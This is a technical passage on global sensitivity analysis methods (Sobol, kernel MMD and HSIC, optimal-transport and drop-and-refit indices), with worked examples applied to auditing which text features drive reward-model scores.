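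Measured properties of text meet neither requirement. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) defines a text feature as a function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. The reward model takes the response itself as input, not the number, and there is no general way to reconstruct a text from a row of numbers. *Patterning in Practice* (2026), a study of bias in reward models, includes among its features a response's length in characters and its number of all-caps words of two or more letters. If $U$ contains a response of 20 characters and $V$ contains one with eight all-caps words, exchanging the columns requires a 20-character response with eight such words, which is impossible because the words and the spaces between them take up at least 23 characters. Where a combination is possible, thousands of different texts may fit it, and they will not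 all get the same score.

The assumption that inputs are independent also fails. Lamparth and colleagues expect length, sycophancy, politeness and hedging to be correlated, and they measured a coupling between length and sycophancy in the responses of eight language models.

A language model can rewrite a response to vary one attribute, but the rewrite may change others too. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, rewrote responses to reverse their sentiment, then rewrote them again to restore it. If only the sentiment had changed, the distribution of rewards should have returned to the original, but it shifted. One reason may be that the rewriter, GPT-4o, nearly always corrected typing errors. They therefore compare the first rewrite with the second instead of with the original, so that both texts have been rewritten. This estimates the average effect of changing one attribute,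 but not its share of the variance.

First-order indices can still be estimated for text, because they need only a sample of scored responses. To estimate the index for length, the auditor can sort the responses into, say, 30 groups by length, average the scores in each group, and divide the variance of these averages by the variance of all the scores. When features are dependent, though, the first-order indices are no longer part of a decomposition that adds up to 1.

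### When the features leave noise behind

The total index assumes that a text's score doesn't vary once all the features are known. This assumption fails because measured features never determine the score completely, and because some reward models predict a distribution of scores even for a fixed text.

A version of Bénard and colleagues' example has two yes-or-no features, $A$ and $B$, each of which holds independently with probability 1/2. The output $Y$ is normally distributed, with mean 0.8 if $A$ holds and 0 otherwise, and standard deviation 2 if $B$ holds and 1 otherwise. $A$ might mean that the answer contains a worked example, which readers like a little, and $B$ that it contains a joke, which some readers love and others hate.

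The law of total variance gives the variance of $Y$. The mean is 0 or 0.8 with equal probability, so its variance is $0.4^2 = 0.16$. The variance around the mean is 1 or 4, which averages 2.5. Together,

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = 0.16 + 2.5 = 2.66.$$

The first-order index of $A$ is $0.16/2.66 = 0.06$. For $B$ it is 0, because $B$ never moves the mean.

Suppose the auditor now applies the usual formula for the total index, $1 - \mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_{-j}])/\mathrm{Var}(Y)$. Leaving out $B$ leaves $A$, which explains 0.16 of the variance, so the formula gives $B$ an index of $1 - 0.16/2.66 = 0.94$. $B$ does matter, but the formula would also give 0.94 to a third coin $C$ that has nothing to do with $Y$, because the features left after removing $C$ also explain 0.16. Nearly all of the index is noise that no feature accounts for.

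Kotlyarov and Prikhodko (2018), in *Calibration of Sobol indices estimates in case of noisy output*, turn a coin like $C$ into a correction. They add a dummy input that the function ignores, compute its total index $T_0$, and replace every total index $T_j$ by

$$\frac{T_j - T_0}{1 - T_0}.$$

This gives $B$ an index of 0 and $A$ an index of 1. The formula's derivation assumes that the noise does not depend on the inputs. Here the noise depends on $B$, but the result still holds for the mean of $Y$, because $T_j$ and $T_0$ contain the same noise and the subtraction removes it. The drawback is that dividing by $1 - T_0$, which is only 0.06 here, magnifies errors. An error of 0.01 in the numerator becomes an error of about 0.17 in the corrected index.

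Noise on this scale is realistic for human judgments. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), a study of how people rate AI responses, regressed ratings on all the measured text features, the model that wrote each response and the response's position on the screen. Together, these explained 25.6% of the variance in ratings within conversations. The uncorrected formula would give every feature in that regression a total index of at least 0.74, even if the feature were irrelevant. A more flexible regression might explain more, and a reward model may be more predictable than the people it imitates, so these figures are only a rough guide for an audit.

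A cleaner solution is to apply the index to the conditional mean $m(X) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X]$ instead of $Y$. Since $m$ has no noise, the formulas are valid again. In the example, $m = 0.8A$, where $A$ is coded as 1 or 0, so both indices are 1 for $A$ and 0 for $B$. If the model outputs a mean, the auditor can use it directly. Otherwise, the auditor can estimate $m$ by regressing the scores on the features. *Sensitivity Analysis in the Presence of Intrinsic Stochasticity for Discrete Fracture Network* (2023) applies this approach to simulated cracks in rock and reports the random seed's share of the variance separately.

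Computing first-order indices for the mean of $Y$ instead of $Y$ itself does not change their ranking. Zhu and Sudret (2020), in *Global sensitivity analysis for stochastic simulators based on generalized lambda surrogate models*, show that the numerators are identical and only the denominator differs. The index for $A$ rises from 0.06, its share of the total variance, to 1, its share of the explained variance.

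### Noise as one more input

*Global sensitivity analysis of computer models with functional inputs* (2008) proposed another approach, which treats the noise itself as an input. The example becomes $Y = 0.8A + (1+B)Z$, where $Z$ is a standard normal draw and $B$ is 1 or 0. All the variance can now be attributed to the inputs, with 6% due to $A$, 85% to $Z$ alone, and 9% to the interaction of $B$ with $Z$. $B$ therefore has a total index of 0.09, which seems fair for a feature that only amplifies noise.

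However, this index depends on how the program generates the noise. Suppose it multiplies $Z$ by −2 instead of 2 when $B$ holds. The normal distribution is symmetric, so $Y$ has the same distribution for every combination of $A$ and $B$, yet the total index of $B$ rises to 0.85. *Sobol' Matrices for Multi-Output Models with Quantified Uncertainty* (Milton and Brown, 2025) represents noise as a uniform number between 0 and 1 that selects a quantile of the predicted distribution. Using that convention consistently for every input gives $B$ a total index of 0.09. Without such a convention, two auditors could get very different results from the same predictions. Zhu and Sudret prefer indices that depend only on the statistical relation between inputs and output, partly because analysts cannot control the noise in many simulators.

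### Separate indices for the mean and the spread

If a model predicts both a mean and a standard deviation, the auditor can treat these as two noise-free outputs and compute Sobol indices for each. *Analyzing Stochastic Computer Models* (2020), a review, describes this kind of separate analysis for simulators whose noise level varies with the inputs. For the two-feature example the results are:

| Output | Variance of the output | Index of $A$ | Index of $B$ |
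|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted mean | 0.16 | 1 | 0 |
| Predicted standard deviation | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |

First-order and total indices are equal here because neither output contains an interaction. The analysis needs no more model calls than before, since each call returns both outputs.

Any audit should include the second column of the table. An index of 1 for $B$ means that $B$ accounts for all the variation in the spread, however small that variation is. The index would still be 1 if $B$ raised the standard deviation from 1 to only 1.01.

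Sobol indices also depend on the scale used to measure the spread. Suppose two independent coins each double the standard deviation when they land heads. On a logarithmic scale their effects add, so there is no interaction. The interaction accounts for 5% of the variance in the standard deviation and 15% of the variance in its square. The logarithm seems the natural choice when features multiply the spread, but the auditor should pick a scale before seeing the results.

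If a reward model predicts a Gaussian, as Sun and colleagues' model does, the mean and standard deviation determine the whole distribution, so analyzing both covers everything the model predicts. If a model can predict other shapes, the two analyses can miss differences between distributions. Suppose one group of answers gets scores from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a second group gets −1 or +1 with equal probability. Readers split into two camps over the second group, but both groups have the same mean and standard deviation, so a feature that separates them gets an index of 0 in both analyses.

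Skew can disappear in the same way, which is a more serious problem for value models. Suppose one kind of state leads to a return of $-3$ with probability 0.1 and $+1/3$ otherwise, while another leads to $+3$ with probability 0.1 and $-1/3$ otherwise. Both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, but the first carries a risk of a large loss and the second a chance of a large gain. Puy and colleagues warn that variance may be a poor summary of uncertainty when the output is highly skewed or has several peaks.

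Quantiles offer a partial remedy. Zhu and Sudret note that one can compute Sobol indices for any summary of the predicted distribution, such as its 95% quantile. The 5% quantile separates the two kinds of state, since it is −3 for one and $-1/3$ for the other. But the auditor has to guess which quantile to use. At the 16% quantile, the normal scores and the two-peaked scores agree almost exactly, at about −1. A distance between whole distributions removes the need to choose a quantile.

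## Comparing whole distributions

Sobol indices and the alternatives to them share a general form, the average distance between the output's overall distribution and its distribution once a feature is known. In Da Veiga's notation,

$$S_j = \mathbb{E}_{X_j}\big[d(P_Y,\; P_{Y \mid X_j})\big].$$

Here $P_Y$ is the distribution of $Y$, $P_{Y \mid X_j}$ is its distribution given $X_j$, and $d$ is the distance between them. Sobol indices compare only the means, while other distances also respond to changes in spread, skew or the number of peaks.

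The two yes-or-no features from the last section are a convenient test case. $A$ raises the mean of a normally distributed score by 0.8, and $B$ increases its standard deviation from 1 to 2. Sobol indices of the mean assign all the importance to $A$ and none to $B$.

### Borgonovo's index

Borgonovo's 2007 index measures the area between two density curves:

$$\delta_j = \mathbb{E}_{X_j}\left[\tfrac{1}{2}\int \big|f_Y(y) - f_{Y \mid X_j}(y)\big|\,dy\right].$$

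The factor of one half keeps the result between 0 and 1. Da Veiga leaves it out, so values from different papers can differ by a factor of two. *Simultaneous estimation of complementary moment independent sensitivity measures for reliability analysis* (2019) extends the definition to outputs that have no density, such as a score that takes only a few values.

In the example, the distributions of scores with $A$ and without it overlap by 77%, so 23% of the area under each lies outside the other. The overall distribution is the average of the two, so the index of $A$ is half of 23%, or 0.12. For $B$, the overlap is 70% and the index is 0.15. The index therefore detects the feature that Sobol indices of the mean miss. It also does not require independent features, as *Uncertainty Modeling and Analysis of the European X-ray Free Electron Laser Cavities* (2019) notes in applying it to the manufacture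 of accelerator parts.

However, the index ignores how far the scores move, which is a serious omission for someone auditing a reward. Borgonovo, Figalli and colleagues (2024), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis Via Optimal Transport*, show that the index equals the least probability that must be moved to turn one distribution into the other, regardless of how far it moves. A feature that shifts a tight cluster of scores from 2 to 2.1 can therefore have the same index as one that shifts it from 2 to 20.

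*The f-Sensitivity Index* (2015), which generalises Borgonovo's index, also points out that a density is harder to estimate than a variance. The study of accelerator parts estimates densities by replacing each observation with a small bump and adding the bumps up, with software choosing their width. If the bumps are too narrow, two samples from the same distribution look different, and if they are too wide, a real difference disappears. Comparing cumulative distributions, which give the share of scores below each value, avoids the need to estimate densities. An index based on the Cramér–von Mises distance averages the squared differences between these distributions.

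The index also has no ANOVA decomposition. Suppose the score is $X_1 + 2X_2$, where $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent fair coins worth 0 or 1, so that the scores 0, 1, 2 and 3 are equally likely. Learning one coin's value leaves two possible scores, which gives each coin an index of 1/2. Learning both values leaves one score, which gives a joint index of 3/4. Subtracting the two individual indices from the joint one gives an "interaction" of −1/4, even though the score is a plain sum. Da Veiga objects that without a decomposition, nothing guarantees that such a subtraction isolates an interaction, and there is no natural total to divide by.

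### A distance built from similarities

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) needs no density estimates. It starts from a kernel, a function that scores how similar two outputs are. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel,

$$k(y,y') = \exp\left(-\frac{(y-y')^2}{2h^2}\right),$$

where $h$ is the bandwidth. With $h=1$, two equal scores have a similarity of 1, scores 1 apart have 0.61, and scores 3 apart have 0.01.

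To compare two distributions, draw $Y$ and $Y'$ independently from the first and $Z$ and $Z'$ from the second. If the distributions differ, draws from the same one should on average be more alike than draws from different ones. The squared MMD measures by how much:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(Y,Y') + \mathbb{E}\,k(Z,Z') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(Y,Z).$$

The last section ended with two pairs of distributions with equal means and equal standard deviations. One pair is a standard normal and a distribution with half its weight on −1 and half on +1. With $h=1$, the average similarity is 0.577 within the normal, 0.568 within the two-peaked distribution and 0.551 between them, so the squared MMD is about 0.04. The other pair is two skewed returns, one with a rare large loss and the other with a rare large gain. The average similarity is 0.821 within each and 0.654 between them, so the squared MMD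 is 0.33.

Using the squared MMD as the distance $d$ gives the MMD index. Most of the terms cancel, leaving

$$\mathbb{E}_{X_j}\big[\mathrm{MMD}^2(P_Y, P_{Y\mid X_j})\big] = \mathbb{E}\,k\big(Y,Y^{(j)}\big) - \mathbb{E}\,k(Y,Y'),$$

where $Y^{(j)}$ is the output for a second input that shares only feature $j$ with the first, and $Y'$ is the output for an unrelated input. In words, the index is how much more alike two outputs become, on average, when their inputs share the feature.

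This form leads directly to estimators. If the features are independent and the auditor can set them, pick-freeze works as before with the same number of model calls, but uses kernel similarities instead of products of outputs. For texts that already have scores, Da Veiga adapts a rank-based method. The auditor sorts the responses by length, computes the similarity between each response's score and the score of the next longer one, averages these, and subtracts the average similarity over all pairs. Neighbours in the sorted list have nearly the same length, so they stand in for responses that share it. The same scored responses can be used for every feature, but the method gives only first-order indices. Indices for sets of features need neighbours in several dimensions, which Bénard and colleagues say work poorly beyond a few features, so they estimate the conditional distributions with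 random forests.

### Which differences a kernel can detect

A kernel is *characteristic* if its MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The Gaussian kernel is characteristic at every bandwidth, but the linear kernel $k(y,y') = yy'$ is not, because its squared MMD is the squared difference between the means. Da Veiga uses this identity to show that Sobol indices are MMD indices with a linear kernel.

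The cases in between are easier to understand if one writes the kernel as a sum of products, $k(y,y') = \sum_r \phi_r(y)\,\phi_r(y')$, where each $\phi_r$ is some transformation of the output. Da Veiga shows that

$$\mathbb{E}_{X_j}\big[\mathrm{MMD}^2(P_Y, P_{Y\mid X_j})\big] = \sum_r \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[\phi_r(Y)\mid X_j]\big).$$

Each term is the numerator of a first-order Sobol index for one transformed output. For example, the kernel $yy' + (yy')^2$ has two transformations, the score and its square. $A$ gets 0.16 from the score and 0.10 from the square, while $B$ gets 0 from the score and 2.25 from the square. This kernel detects $B$ but would miss the difference between the two skewed returns, because their means and mean squares are equal. The Gaussian kernel has infinitely many transformations, which can be written as sine and cosine waves of the score. A wide bandwidth gives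 most weight to slow waves. A slow sine wave is nearly a straight line over the range of actual scores, so the index then mostly reflects the mean.

The sum also explains Da Veiga's main theorem. When the features are independent, each transformed output has its own ANOVA decomposition, and adding these up gives one for the kernel:

$$\mathbb{E}\,k(Y,Y) - \mathbb{E}\,k(Y,Y') = \sum_{G} \mathrm{MMD}^2_G,$$

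with one term for each set $G$ of features. The left side takes the place of the variance. Each term is what the set contributes beyond its smaller subsets, and no term can be negative. Da Veiga describes this as the first such decomposition for indices other than Sobol's. It permits total indices as well as first-order ones.

This decomposition can show an interaction even when the score has none. With a kernel that gives 1 to identical outputs and 0 to all others, the two coins in the sum $X_1 + 2X_2$ and their interaction each receive a third of the total. This is tidier than −1/4, but the score is still a plain sum. The interaction arises because learning both coins narrows the possible outputs by more than the two separate gains combined.

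An auditor who cares only about whether a value model's returns fall below −1 can also choose a kernel that equals 1 when two returns are on the same side of that threshold and 0 otherwise. The MMD index then equals the Sobol index of a yes-or-no output that records whether the return is below −1. For the two skewed return distributions, the probability of such a return is 0.1 in one kind of state and 0 in the other. If the two are equally common, the feature that separates them has an index of 5%.

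### The two features with a Gaussian kernel

For normal distributions the average similarity has a closed form. If one score comes from $N(a,s^2)$ and the other from $N(b,t^2)$, it is

$$\frac{h}{\sqrt{h^2+s^2+t^2}}\;\exp\left(-\frac{(a-b)^2}{2(h^2+s^2+t^2)}\right).$$

Two responses that have neither $A$ nor $B$ both draw from $N(0,1)$, for example, so with $h=1$ their similarity is $1/\sqrt{3} = 0.577$. Averaging over the possible pairs gives four numbers:

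- 0.4553 for responses that share both features;
- 0.4378 for responses that share $B$, whatever their values of $A$;
- 0.4318 for responses that share $A$, whatever their values of $B$;
- 0.4177 for unrelated responses.

Learning both features raises the average similarity by $0.4553 - 0.4177 = 0.0376$, which is the explained variation. Losing $A$ while keeping $B$ lowers the average similarity by $0.4553 - 0.4378 = 0.0175$, which is 0.47 of the explained variation, so the total index of $A$ is 0.47. Losing $B$ while keeping $A$ lowers it by 0.0235, so the total index of $B$ is 0.63. The first-order indices are 0.37 and 0.53. The remaining 0.09 is an interaction, which arises because a shift of 0.8 makes a larger difference to narrowly spread scores than to widely spread ones.

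These indices divide by the explained variation, as Bénard and colleagues do. Da Veiga divides by the total, $\mathbb{E}\,k(Y,Y) - \mathbb{E}\,k(Y,Y')$, which here is $1 - 0.4177 = 0.5823$. The two denominators are equal for a simulator without noise, but these features explain only 6.5% of the total, so using Da Veiga's denominator lowers the first-order indices from 0.37 and 0.53 to 0.024 and 0.035.

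The ranking is the same either way, but noise inflates total indices computed with the usual formula, as it does for Sobol indices. Here the formula gives 0.97 to $A$, 0.98 to $B$ and 0.94 to an irrelevant coin. Dividing by the explained variation fixes this only if the numerator is also changed to the explained variation lost when the feature is removed, as in the calculation above.

If a reward model predicts a distribution for each text, we can also remove the noise by treating each predicted distribution as a single output, as Da Veiga proposes. The input then determines the output again. This method needs a kernel that measures the similarity of two distributions, for instance $\exp(-\lambda\,\mathrm{MMD}^2)$, so we have to choose a second scale, $\lambda$, in addition to the bandwidth.

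### How the bandwidth changes the ranking

Nothing in the example singles out $h=1$, and other bandwidths give quite different results:

| Bandwidth $h$ | Total index of $A$ | Total index of $B$ | Explained share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 6.5% |
| 1.46 (median distance) | 0.48 | 0.59 | 7.9% |
| 2.93 (twice the median) | 0.59 | 0.44 | 8.3% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 6.4% |
| Very large | 1 | 0 | 6.0% |

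The order reverses a little above $h=2$. As the bandwidth grows, the kernel indices approach the Sobol indices of the mean. A characteristic kernel guarantees that $B$ has a positive index at any finite bandwidth, but the index can be arbitrarily small.

(Bénard and colleagues' estimates of 0.21 and 0.76 are not directly comparable with these. Their data contained a further feature correlated with the one that shifts the mean, which could partly replace it.)

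Barr and Rabitz (2022), in *Kernel-based Global Sensitivity Analysis Obtained from a Single Data Set*, recommend two rules of thumb for the bandwidth. One is the median distance between pairs of outputs, which is 1.46 here. The other is the square root of the summed output variances, which for a single output is its standard deviation, 1.63 here. $B$ ranks first under both rules. Barr and Rabitz acknowledge that sensitivity analysis has no procedure that prescribes a kernel in advance. Statisticians testing whether two samples differ can choose the kernel that makes a difference easiest to detect, but that kernel won't necessarily weigh differences as an auditor would.

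The median rule adapts to the units of the output, so doubling every score doubles the bandwidth and leaves the indices unchanged. But the rule sets the bandwidth from all the variation in the scores, including variation irrelevant to the audit. If the auditor pools responses to different prompts without centring their scores, the arbitrary per-prompt constants left by Bradley–Terry training may inflate the median distance and therefore the bandwidth. The index would then respond mainly to differences in average score.

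For models trained with the Bradley–Terry loss, reward has a natural unit because reward differences determine the preference probabilities. Differences of about 1 count as substantial at a bandwidth of 1 but negligible at a bandwidth of 10. It seems sensible to choose a few bandwidths before computing anything, such as 1, the median, half the median and twice the median, and to report the Sobol indices of the mean alongside the results. If a feature ranks first at every bandwidth, its rank is not due to the choice of bandwidth. If the order changes, as it does here between the median and twice the median, the features act on different scales, which a single ranking would hide.

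### Measuring dependence with HSIC

The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) applies the MMD to pairs. Suppose an auditor has a list of responses with their lengths and scores, then shuffles the scores so that each length gets a random one. If length and score are independent, shuffling makes no difference to the distribution of pairs. Otherwise it does, and HSIC is the squared MMD between the two:

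$$\mathrm{HSIC}(X_j,Y) = \mathrm{MMD}^2\big(P_{X_j,Y},\; P_{X_j}\otimes P_Y\big).$$

The shuffled distribution, written $P_{X_j}\otimes P_Y$, is the product of the marginals. HSIC measures the similarity of two pairs as the similarity of their lengths times the similarity of their scores, so it needs two kernels, one for the feature and one for the output.

One sample of inputs and outputs is enough to estimate HSIC for every feature and every set of features, and the error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size. This makes HSIC attractive when each model call takes a lot of compute. It also suits text, because it doesn't require setting features to chosen values.

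HSIC also has an ANOVA decomposition, but under stricter conditions than the MMD index. The features must be independent, and the kernel for a set of features must be a product of factors $1 + k_l(x_l,x_l')$, where each $k_l$ averages to zero over the distribution of its feature. An ordinary Gaussian kernel does not average to zero, but Da Veiga describes a correction that makes it do so by subtracting a term computed from the feature's distribution. The analyst of a simulator specifies that distribution, but the auditor of a text model has to estimate it from data, and Da Veiga left the effect of estimating it to future work. When the conditions hold, dividing each term of the decomposition by the HSIC between all the features together and the output gives indices that are shares of explained dependence.

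HSIC turns into the MMD index in the limit where the feature's kernel is so narrow that only equal values count as similar, with a suitable weight for how common each value is. For a fair coin coded as −1 or +1, no limit is necessary, because the kernel $k_l(x,x') = xx'$ averages to zero and $1 + xx'$ is 2 when the coins agree and 0 when they differ. With $h=1$ for the output, the HSIC of $A$ is 0.014, exactly its unnormalised MMD index. For length, which takes many values, a kernel of moderate width treats 200 and 210 words as nearly the same. This reduces noise in the estimate but smooths over abrupt changes, such as a penalty that begins at 205 words.

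*A new kernel-based approach for the global sensitivity analysis of models* (2026) notes that HSIC indices are not monotonic in general. A set of features can have a higher index than a larger set that contains it, which should not happen if the index measures information. The paper proposes first-order and total HSIC indices that stay within fixed bounds and allow correlated inputs. *Kernel Tuning for the HSIC-Based Global Sensitivity Analysis of High-Dimensional Models* (2026) deals with models that have many inputs, where badly tuned kernels can make every first-order index tiny, even for inputs that matter. An auditor with 50 text features should therefore not take uniformly small HSIC values as evidence that the features are harmless.

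### Optimal transport

Optimal-transport indices replace similarity with the work needed to turn one distribution into another. Think of each distribution as a pile of sand, and let the cost of moving a grain be the square of the distance it travels. The distance between the piles is the cost of the cheapest plan. For a single output, the cheapest plan matches quantiles, moving the lowest scores to the lowest places and the highest to the highest. Borgonovo and colleagues divide the average cost by its largest possible value, twice the variance:

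$$\iota_j = \frac{1}{2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)}\;\mathbb{E}_{X_j}\left[\int_0^1 \big(Q_Y(u) - Q_{Y\mid X_j}(u)\big)^2\,du\right],$$

where $Q(u)$ is the quantile at level $u$. The index is 0 only if the output is independent of the feature and 1 only if the feature determines the output. Both properties hold for dependent features, and more precise information about a feature never lowers its index.

The auditor has no bandwidth to choose, but the squared cost still imposes a scale by giving a few long moves more weight than many short ones.

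The transport cost also splits into parts that show how each feature changes the output distribution. For a single output, these are the squared difference between the means, the squared difference between the standard deviations, and a remainder for changes in shape. The mean part of the index equals half the first-order Sobol index. In the running example, $A$ gets 0.030 from the mean and less than 0.001 from the spread, while $B$ gets nothing from the mean and 0.045 from the spread.

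Borgonovo and colleagues tested the index on the Ishigami function, a standard benchmark,

$$Y = \sin(X_1)\,(1 + 0.1X_3^4) + 7\sin^2(X_2),$$

with the three inputs independent and uniform between $-\pi$ and $\pi$. The first-order Sobol indices are 0.31, 0.44 and 0. The third input never changes the mean, because it only stretches a sine wave that averages to zero. With 200,000 samples, the transport indices were 0.40, 0.55 and 0.19. For the third input, mean and spread together account for 0.14, which leaves about 0.05 for changes in shape. A total Sobol index would also have revealed this input, through its interaction with $X_1$. The transport index does so without knowledge of $X_1$, which matters when the interacting feature is one nobody thought to measure.

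The auditor can use the same sample for every feature, so the number of model calls does not grow with the number of features. For each feature, the auditor divides the sample into bins by the feature's value and compares each bin with the whole sample. Chiani, Borgonovo and colleagues (2025), in *gsaot*, a software package for these indices, suggest at least 100 observations per bin for samples of up to 10,000, so 3,000 scored responses would allow up to 30 bins. When each response has a single score, the comparison only requires sorting.

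When a model has several outputs, such as separate scores for helpfulness, coherence and verbosity, comparing distributions requires solving an optimisation problem in each bin. In Borgonovo and colleagues' tests with two outputs and 1,000 samples, an exact solver took 2.6 seconds on average, and approximate solvers took about 0.01 seconds. A formula that compares only means and covariances took 0.0003 seconds, but it ignores changes in the distribution's shape.

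Entropic regularisation, a popular fast method, adds a penalty that makes the optimisation easier but also raises every index. In a test with three inputs, the exact index of the least important one was 0.12. It rose to 0.20 with a moderate penalty and to 0.89 with a penalty ten times as large, at which the most important input had an index of 0.96. Even an irrelevant input gets a positive index under this method. The penalty therefore needs to be small, and auditors who use the method should report the penalty's size.

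### Finding out how the distribution changed

An MMD index of 0.63 for $B$ does not indicate whether $B$ widens or narrows the scores. Relabeling $B$ so that it halves the standard deviation from 2 to 1 leaves every kernel index in the table unchanged. Borgonovo's index and the transport index have the same limitation, even though the transport index has a separate part for the spread.

A partial remedy is to look at the distances before averaging them. Chiani and colleagues plot the distance at each value of a feature, which they call the local separation. In their simulation of an insect pest in a forest, the two most influential inputs mattered mainly at extreme values, especially low ones. Barr and Rabitz draw similar curves for the MMD. For a reward model, such a plot could show that length matters only below 50 words, which the index alone would not show.

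The local separation still doesn't show whether the output rises or falls, so one has to plot the conditional distributions to find out. Borgonovo and colleagues did this for a simulated company that assembles products from stocked parts, and found that setting the target stock of one part to zero produced a loss in every simulation. An auditor can likewise plot the distribution of scores separately for short, medium and long responses.

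The direction matters when someone uses the reward model to pick the best of several responses. The highest of 16 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The expected top score rises by 0.8 if all 16 responses have $A$, and by 1.77 (from 1.77 to 3.53) if they all have $B$, even though $B$ doesn't change the mean score. A feature that halved the standard deviation from 2 to 1 would have the same kernel index as $B$ but would lower the expected top score by 1.77.

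## Dropping a feature and refitting

Pick-freeze does not work for measured properties of text, because nobody can set them independently of one another. Drop-and-refit needs only a table of examples, with one column for each feature and one for the output. It estimates total indices even when the features are dependent and leave much of the output unexplained.

### The procedure

1. Divide the examples into a training set and a held-out set.
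2. Fit a model that predicts the output from all the features, and compute its average loss on the held-out set.
3. Delete one feature's column, fit the model again, and compute the new loss.
4. Take the increase in loss as the feature's importance, restore the column, and repeat with the next feature.

Statisticians also call this method leave-one-covariate-out, or LOCO. The refitted model can use the remaining features to make up for the missing one, so the increase in loss measures only the information that no other feature supplies. A feature with a near-duplicate therefore gets a score near zero. Shuffling the column before refitting has the same effect as deleting it, and keeps the number of columns the same.

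### Squared loss and the total Sobol index

Write $m(X) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X]$ for the best prediction from all the features, and $m_{-j}(X) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_{-j}]$ for the best prediction without feature $j$. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, show that with squared loss the increase takes three equivalent forms:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-m_{-j})^2\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-m)^2\big] \;=\; \mathbb{E}\big[(m-m_{-j})^2\big] \;=\; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(m(X)\mid X_{-j})\big].$$

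The first step follows from writing the error $Y - m_{-j}$ as $(Y-m) + (m-m_{-j})$ and squaring. The product of the two parts averages to zero because $Y - m$ has mean zero whatever values the features take. The last form is the unnormalised total Sobol index of the conditional mean. Dividing it by $\mathrm{Var}(Y)$ gives the fall in $R^2$, the share of variance the model explains.

In the example with the two yes-or-no features, $A$ adds 0.8 to the mean and $B$ doubles the standard deviation from 1 to 2. The best possible squared loss is 2.5 with both features, 2.66 without $A$, and 2.5 without $B$, so the importance is 0.16 for $A$ and 0 for $B$. Both losses in each comparison include the noise that inflated the usual total index to 0.94 for an irrelevant coin, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

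*A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2025) collects seven formulas for this index, some of which need no refit. One of them, $\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X_{-j})]$, equals the others only if the features determine the output.

An estimate from the difference in losses can come out slightly negative for an irrelevant feature, which is harmless. An estimate from the squared difference between predictions gives every irrelevant feature a positive score, because two models fitted separately never agree exactly.

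### Log loss and other losses

The procedure can use losses other than squared loss. Reyero Lobo and colleagues define a generalised total index as the increase in any chosen loss when a feature is missing. For a preference dataset, the loss could be the error rate in predicting the judge's choice.

Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability, or probability density, that the model gave to the actual output. With this loss, the index equals the conditional mutual information between the output and the feature given all the other features, which is the average reduction in uncertainty about the output from learning the feature after all the others. The index is zero only if the feature has no effect on the output's distribution once the others are known, so it also detects changes in spread and shape. In the example, dropping $A$ raises the best possible log loss by 0.047 and dropping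 $B$ raises it by 0.093, so $B$ is now about twice as important as $A$.

The Bradley–Terry training loss is a log loss on the judge's choice. If the reward model fits the judge's choices well, retraining it without one input and comparing held-out losses therefore estimates how much information that input adds about those choices beyond what the other inputs provide.

For a continuous output such as a score, log loss needs a model that predicts a density, and a single point whose density is badly underestimated can dominate the average loss. Like Borgonovo's index, mutual information doesn't measure how far the scores move.

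Reyero Lobo and colleagues propose that any importance measure should, at minimum, be zero exactly when the feature adds no information about the output beyond the other features. The squared-loss index meets this requirement only under an assumption such as noise that does not depend on the features. They acknowledge a counterexample in which one feature sets the mean of a normal distribution and another sets its variance. They defend the assumption on the grounds that models can generally capture only means, although some learners are built to capture more.

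### A forest that predicts distributions

A decision tree divides the training examples into groups, called leaves, through a series of splits such as "longer than 200 words". An ordinary random forest fits many trees with some randomness in each and averages their predictions. Each split in these trees is the one that best separates the mean outputs of the two groups it creates.

A distributional random forest picks the split with the largest MMD between the outputs on the two sides, so it can also split on a feature that changes only their spread. For a new input, it returns a weight for every training example. Suppose the forest has two trees, and the new input falls into a leaf with two training examples in the first tree and a leaf with four in the second. An example in both leaves gets a weight of $(1/2 + 1/4)/2 = 3/8$, and an example in neither gets 0. The weights sum to 1, and the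 weighted training outputs form the predicted distribution. One fitted forest can therefore estimate the mean, any quantile, or the probability that a score falls below some threshold.

### The MMD index by refitting

Bénard and colleagues combine this forest with drop-and-refit. Their index for feature $j$ is a ratio of two average squared distances:

$$I_j = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{MMD}^2(P_{Y\mid X},\,P_{Y\mid X_{-j}})\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{MMD}^2(P_Y,\,P_{Y\mid X})\big]}.$$

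The numerator measures how far the predicted distribution moves when the feature is missing. The denominator measures how far all the features together move it from the overall distribution. With a characteristic kernel, the index is positive if the feature changes the output's distribution given the other features, and zero otherwise. It never exceeds 1. With a bandwidth of 1, the index is 0.47 for $A$ and 0.63 for $B$, the same as their total indices in the previous section.

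The computation needs only the forests' weights and a matrix $K$ of similarities between all pairs of training outputs. If $w$ and $w'$ are the two forests' weight vectors for the same input, the squared MMD between their predictions is

$$(w-w')^\top K\,(w-w').$$

Suppose the training scores are 0, 1 and 3. The full forest gives them weights of 1/2, 1/2 and 0, and the forest without length gives them 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The weights differ by 1/4 on the scores 1 and 3. At a bandwidth of 1, the similarity between these two scores is 0.135, so the squared MMD is $(1 + 1 - 2 \times 0.135)/16 = 0.11$. The numerator is the average of this quantity over held-out inputs. The denominator is the same average with $w'$ replaced by the average weight vector over all held-out inputs.

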